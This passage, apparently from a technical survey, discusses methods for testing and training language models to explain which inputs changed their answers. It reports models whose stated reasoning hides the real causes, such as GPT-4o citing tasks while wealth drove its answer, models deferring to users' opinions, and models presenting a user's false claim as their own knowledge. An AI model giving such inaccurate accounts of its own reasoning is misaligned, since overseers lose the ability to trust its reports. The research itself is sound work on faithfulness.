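| Qwen3-8B | Hint in a multiple-choice question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hint in a multiple-choice question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training helped in every row, but the trained models usually remained less accurate than Claude. The larger model still answered "no" too often. Its AUC was better than expected from its accuracy, so its scores ranked the cases better than its yes-or-no answers classified them.

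The improvement does not seem to come from a model's knowledge of its own workings. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse also held. Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for models' own explanations, but on different tasks and without this kind of training.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations to five other models, which predicted the outcomes of edits. Explanations from the trained models helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations confidently named specific edits and were often wrong. Explanations from the untrained models did not help, unlike those in the study by Mayne and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference.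 A patient's record has a few named features that an explanation can list, while the cause of an odd response may be a parameter name in the middle of a long script.

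## Designing an explanation for a chosen change and behaviour

Attribution methods usually begin with a formula, and only later does somebody ask which changes its scores can predict. Ye and colleagues proposed the opposite order in 2021, after they had seen answers change when they shuffled the paragraphs. One should first decide which changes and which behaviours need explaining, and then develop a method for them. They did not spell out a procedure, but later experiments suggest what it would have to include:

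1. Name the behaviour, and say which answers count as the same.
2. Define the family of edits, including how they may vary.
3. Run the model several times on a sample of these edits and on the original.
4. Choose a format that can express the pattern in the results.
5. Test the explanation on edits that played no part in making it, against a predictor that sees everything except the explanation.

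### A document assistant and a conflicting paragraph

Suppose an assistant answers questions by searching a company's files. A user asks when the Lyon factory opened, the search returns one paragraph, and the assistant answers "2014". The operator wants to know whether the answer will change if the search also returns a paragraph that gives 2016.

"The answer changes" is too vague a description of the behaviour. The assistant could switch to 2016, keep 2014, report that its sources disagree, or say something else. Reporting the disagreement may be the best response, but a yes-or-no label would group it with a switch. Responses that neither clearly switch nor keep the answer can be common. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models documents that contradicted facts from their training. On obscure facts, depending on the model, 22% to 51% of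 responses gave neither the document's answer nor the correct one, or hedged between them.

The family of edits has to vary the position of the new paragraph. In biomedical question answering, *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) measured how far models favoured the correct answer over the wrong one. Adding an incorrect document to a correct one reduced this margin by an average of 2.40 when the incorrect document came second and 3.79 when it came first. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) likewise reports that early text has a disproportionate influence when documents disagree. Repeating a claim had less effect when the model had already seen evidence for both sides. The operator should also try adding a paragraph that agrees with the first, because any extra text might change the answer.

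The table gives the share of runs in which the assistant switches to 2016, for two kinds of source and two positions. The results are invented.

| Position of the new paragraph | Newspaper report | Company's own page |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 10% | 20% |
| First | 20% | 80% |

The table is a suitable format for this pattern, and so is a sentence stating that the assistant usually switches when a company page with a different date comes first. A heat map of the original text can't express the pattern, because the paragraph that gives 2016 is not in that text and so has no tokens to score, and the score of "2014" is the same for all four cells. Separate scores for position and source would not be enough either. Position and source each raise the rate by 10 points alone, which suggests 30% for both together, but the actual rate is 80%.

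To test that sentence, the operator would use it to forecast the assistant's answers to new questions with new conflicting paragraphs. A second forecaster would see the same questions and paragraphs, in the same order, but not the sentence. If the sentence changes whether a forecast is correct in 15% of cases, the test needs about 240 cases for a 5-point gain in accuracy to equal twice its standard error.

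The assistant's written reasoning seems a poor alternative to the table, because it changes little when the decision changes. Jeripity Venkata found 71 cases in which a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under another, and compared the two pieces of reasoning. The average similarity was 0.784 for opposite decisions, compared with 0.817 for identical decisions and 0.14 for texts about unrelated questions. In one case, a document called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the same three facts about him under both prompts, but accepted the claim under one and rejected it under the other.

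These figures probably understate how informative the reasoning is, because Jeripity Venkata first deleted phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which a reader might use to tell which source the model followed. Still, the facts stated in a model's reasoning seem to be a poor guide to its choice. Earlier work by the same researcher found that models are less likely to follow a document that contradicts a famous fact, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. For public facts, an explanation should therefore also beat a forecast from page views alone, a baseline that is unavailable for facts such as a factory's opening date in private files.

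### Measuring the effects of whole concepts

The choice between "newspaper" and "company page" affects many words at once, so the natural unit for such an explanation is a concept. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, estimate the effects of concepts from edited inputs. A language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the ages of two job candidates, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else kept. The model under study then answers each version 50 times. With $x_1, \dots, x_K$ for the edited versions of question $x$ and $P(y \mid x)$ for the distribution of answers, the effect of the concept is

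$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(y \mid x_k)\,\|\,P(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It measures how much the answers change but not which answer becomes more likely, so a user who needs to know that has to look at the distributions themselves.

Estimates are still noisy with fifty answers per version, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to the whole dataset and assume that concepts in the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size. This makes better use of the data, but it can pull the estimate for an unusual question towards the category's average.

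They compared the effects with the concepts that models cite in their self-explanations. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 and their tasks had an effect of 0.03. Its explanations always cited the tasks and never the wealth.

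Removing the wealth labels and swapping them gave different information. On the original question, the model almost always answered that the matter was undetermined. Without the labels, it often chose the man who asked for help, which suggests that the labels had triggered a cautious answer. With the labels swapped, it became more likely to choose this man, now described as rich. An average over both edits hides this difference, so someone who cares about one kind of edit should report its effect separately.

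Across 30 questions about social bias, the correlation between measured effects and cited concepts was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The order of the models is uncertain because the 90% intervals overlap widely (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o). The editing model also made some mistakes. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, because the old value may still be clear from the unedited text, as it was for Ulrich Walter from the mention of the West German aerospace agency.

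The resulting list of effects is an explanation designed for a stated family of edits, but it summarises completed runs. Using it to forecast new cases requires assuming that similar concepts have similar effects. Matton and colleagues did not test such forecasts.

### Training reasoning that supports predictions

Another approach is to train the model until its own reasoning lets a reader predict its other answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this in repeated rounds:

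1. They make pairs of questions. In one setting, the first question contains a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer, and the second is the same question without it. In the other setting, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different mixture of substances.
2. The model under study answers both questions, with written reasoning.
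3. A second model, the simulator, reads the first question with its reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the second question.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model under study rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
5. Training makes the reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and the reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, which provides the necessary baseline. Training gives more weight to cases where the reasoning changed whether the prediction was correct.

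In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it was not. The model, gpt-oss-120b, answers "no" with this opinion in the prompt and "yes" without it. Before training, its reasoning presented the act as minor. After training, the model still deferred to the user, but readers could now tell from its reasoning, which first argued that the act was inconsiderate and then stated that the model would adjust its answer to match her view.

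With hints, the training raised the simulator's score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets, but with related questions it raised the score by only about 2 points. On two of the datasets, the benefit of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On two others, predictions improved because the model's answers became easier to guess even without the reasoning. Predictions did not improve on MMLU's exam questions.

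Part of the contrast arises because Hase and Potts use different metrics for related questions and hints. For related questions, they report accuracy. For hints, they report the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies. Suppose a hint changes 20% of answers. A simulator that always predicts no influence is 80% accurate but has a geometric mean of zero. Detecting half of the influenced answers with no false alarms would raise its accuracy by 10 points and its geometric mean by 71.

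The more important reason is probably that a hint shows the model what it has to explain. When the prompt contains a professor's opinion, the only open question is whether that opinion mattered. Hase and Potts tested this by moving the hint to the second question, so that the model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a hint it had not seen. It could only guess which of six hints would appear, so its reasoning might discuss a comment that marks the correct answer when the second question quoted a professor. A related question can differ in even more ways, too many for reasoning of reasonable length to cover.

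Good training examples were also harder to produce for related questions. Rewriting succeeded for nearly all the hints, but for at most 70% to 80% of the related questions. On MMLU, related questions may test knowledge that the reasoning doesn't include, as the dollar-bill question did.

The document assistant is one of the harder cases until the conflicting paragraph arrives, because the assistant would have to anticipate it. Asking about a specific edit removes this difficulty. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict whether removing a given part of the input, such as a hint, would change the answer, and what the new answer would be. They found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. The models trained on claims from CHIVE showed no such advantage, so the advantage may depend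 on the task.

Once the paragraph is in the prompt, the operator can ask the easier question of whether the answer depended on it.

### Training answers to name what they depended on

CREDIT, the method that *Did the Model Use That?* introduced in October 2026, trains models to answer that question. Each prompt contains a question and a piece of outside information $s$ that supports a known answer $a_s$. The model ends its response with a line that names the information its answer relied on, or "none". To find out what the line should contain, the researchers run the model four more times without $s$ and count how often it gives $a_s$ anyway. With $a$ for the model's answer when $s$ is present and $c$ for this count, the label is

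$$\text{influence}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a_s \text{ and } c \le 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } a \ne a_s \text{ or } c \ge 3 \\ \text{unscored} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, a user suggests that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses, and the model agrees. It also answers "32" in all four runs without the suggestion, so the suggestion did not influence its answer. Another user wrongly suggests that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*. The model agrees, but without the suggestion it answers "Bobby Ewing" all four times, so the suggestion did influence its answer.

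The definition leaves out some effects. If a wrong suggestion makes the model switch to a third answer, the label is still 0. For the document assistant, a paragraph that gives 2016 and causes the answer "2015" would count as having no influence.

The researchers then replace only the last line of each response with the correct one and fine-tune the model on the edited responses. They use four types of information: user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential pieces that the model names and the share of other pieces that it leaves out. A model that always writes "none" scores 0.50. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B with user suggestions.

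| Version of the model | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions not named | Other suggestions wrongly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Untrained, with the criterion stated in the prompt | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| Trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

The model trained on shuffled labels learned the format without learning when to use it, so the gain must come from the measured labels. The reasoning-trained model acknowledged influence in its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but this did not carry over to the line the user sees. CREDIT also improved three other models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to between 0.85 and 0.90.

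On a larger set of questions, three CREDIT models scored 0.79 to 0.81, while eleven frontier models, which had the instruction but no training, scored 0.50 to 0.66. When a suggestion had changed the answer, GPT-6.1-sol named it in 17% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 10%. GPT-5.5 named it in 55% of cases, but also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

A much simpler rule, which credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, does nearly as well as CREDIT overall, scoring between 0.76 and 0.89. It works because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer without the suggestion. However, the rule cannot distinguish between answers that match a suggestion, since it credits the suggestion for all of them. On those answers, the three main CREDIT models scored between 0.69 and 0.82.

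The researchers also made the comparison required by the last step of the procedure. Among answers that adopted the suggestion, a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer predicted whether the suggestion had influenced the answer with an AUC of 0.78. Adding the model's own statement raised the AUC to 0.87, so the statement contains information that the prompt alone does not provide. When the classifier was also told whether the suggestion was correct, it reached 0.91 without the statement, and the statement added only 0.03.

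The results most relevant to the document assistant concern long passages and conflicting sources. When a long passage argued for a false answer to a science question, the untrained Qwen3-8B said the passage influenced its answer in 98% of the cases where it did, but also in 65% of those where it did not. Training reduced these false attributions to between 21% and 38%, and the model still credited influential passages at least 86% of the time. When a prompt contained two conflicting pieces, CREDIT raised balanced accuracy from 0.61–0.67 to 0.75–0.79, but crediting whichever piece supports the model's answer scored 0.82–0.96 on the same prompts. An operator who knows that one paragraph gives 2014 and the other 2016 may therefore learn more from the model's answer than from its statement about which paragraph influenced it.

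The trained model wrongly claimed in the Monopoly example that it would not have answered "32" without the user, and in the *Dallas* example it wrongly presented J.R. Ewing as its own knowledge. Of 50 sampled false attributions, 48 were of the Monopoly kind, where the model treated agreement with the user as dependence on the user.

### The option of running the changed input

When someone can name the change, they can run the model on the changed input instead of using any of these methods. In the CREDIT experiments, a single extra run without the suggestion recovered the influence label with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. This figure is slightly optimistic because that run was one of the four used to determine the label. An operator who already has the paragraph that gives 2016 should add it to the input and run the model.

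One reply is that the person may not know which change to try. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation in decisions about hiring, loans and university admission. A language model reads 30 of the applications and lists attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, the procedure makes two versions of many applications, one in which the attribute is prominent and one without it. If the attribute has no effect, then among the pairs that receive different decisions, each version should be favoured about equally often. The procedure drops attributes that the model being tested cites as reasons in more than 30% of its responses.

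This revealed influences that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of the writing. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 applications. Rerunning one applicant's form would probably not have shown an effect that small.

However, the procedure found these causes by guessing them and running the model to check. It used no attribution method, and the model that made the guesses never saw the decisions. So when the cause is unknown, it makes sense to search systematically, but there isn't yet a reason to expect an explanation to help. Suggestions from the model being explained could shorten the search. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and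 the share of edits that worked rose strongly with model size. Such an edit can be checked in one run, but an edit that works does not show what other edits would do.

The number of edits is a stronger argument. If an answer draws on 20 paragraphs, testing each of them with four runs takes 80 runs, and testing every pair takes another 760. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the number of queries rises steeply when several features can change together. Arcuschin and colleagues saved about a third of the work by stopping early when an attribute's effect was already clear or was unlikely to become so. That helps an auditor, but rerunning the model for every answer a service gives is still impractical. CREDIT needs extra runs only during training and then produces the statement along with the answer. It can also help users who receive one response and can't remove what the operator put into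 the prompt.

Some information cannot be edited cleanly. The CREDIT researchers mention system prompts, tool outputs midway through an agent's work, and conversation history, which cannot always be removed without changing the task. For medical questions, Matton and colleagues only removed clinical facts rather than altering them, because it is hard to judge what a small change in a measurement of heart function should imply. Arcuschin and colleagues use a language model to filter out edits with side effects, but some odd combinations remain, such as an applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

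The lack of a clean edit is a weaker argument for explanations than it seems, because without one the explanations can't be checked. A method trained on removable information has to generalise to information that nobody can remove, and there are no labels to show whether it does. A result from CREDIT gives reason for caution, because training barely improved Qwen3-8B's performance on a type of information not used in training. Its balanced accuracy on removable notes in the system prompt was 0.62 before training and 0.63 after.

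An explanation is most likely to be worth producing when it covers many cases with less computation than running the model on all of them. For example, the operator of the document assistant could measure its responses to 200 questions with conflicting paragraphs, then use the results to predict its responses to thousands of others. The operator can check a sample of those predictions by running the assistant on the same questions.

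### When a method meets a different kind of edit

A method designed for one family of edits may fail on another, and training on the first can make it perform worse on the second than it did without training. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to report only the influence of user suggestions, its balanced accuracy on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. It had learned to name the user's suggestion or nothing. Training on all four types of information raised its score on tool outputs to 0.84. The model also improved on two types it had not trained on, from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in a question's metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 for users who claimed to be experts. With different wording, those gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08.

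Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They rewarded models for mentioning an inserted word or a user's opinion if and only if it had changed the answer. In one example, inserting "secretly" turns staying late to finish a colleague's report from a helpful act into an attempt to take credit. They measured the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and whether the model mentioned it, which is 1 if the model mentions exactly the insertions that mattered. The correlation reached 0.691 on datasets not used in training. When models were trained on one type of insertion and tested on the other, the best result was 0.178, which only one of the two models achieved.

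Cheah and colleagues also point out that their labels can become outdated, because they measured which insertions changed the answer before training, and training can alter the answers. An explanation may then be correct for the original model but not for the trained one. The CREDIT researchers avoided this problem in their tests by measuring influence again for each trained model.

Even a small difference in the edit can matter. Hase and Potts found that their training carried over well to new datasets, but not between hints and related questions. It also did little for hints that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Training on these hints raised the geometric mean on new questions only from 53% to 57%, while training on hints that favour an answer raised it from 34% to 72%. The model had learned the training examples perfectly, so more training on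 them would not have helped.

For the document assistant, a random split of the questions would therefore be too easy a test. The operator should leave out a whole kind of edit, such as every paragraph from a newspaper or every case where the new paragraph comes first, and see whether the explanation still improves the forecasts on those cases. If it does not, its stated scope should exclude them. The operator should also tell the people who read the explanation what its scope is. A user who sees "none" after an answer may take it as proof that the model relied on its own knowledge, so *Did the Model Use That?* recommends continuing to audit high-stakes uses by rerunning the model without each piece of information.
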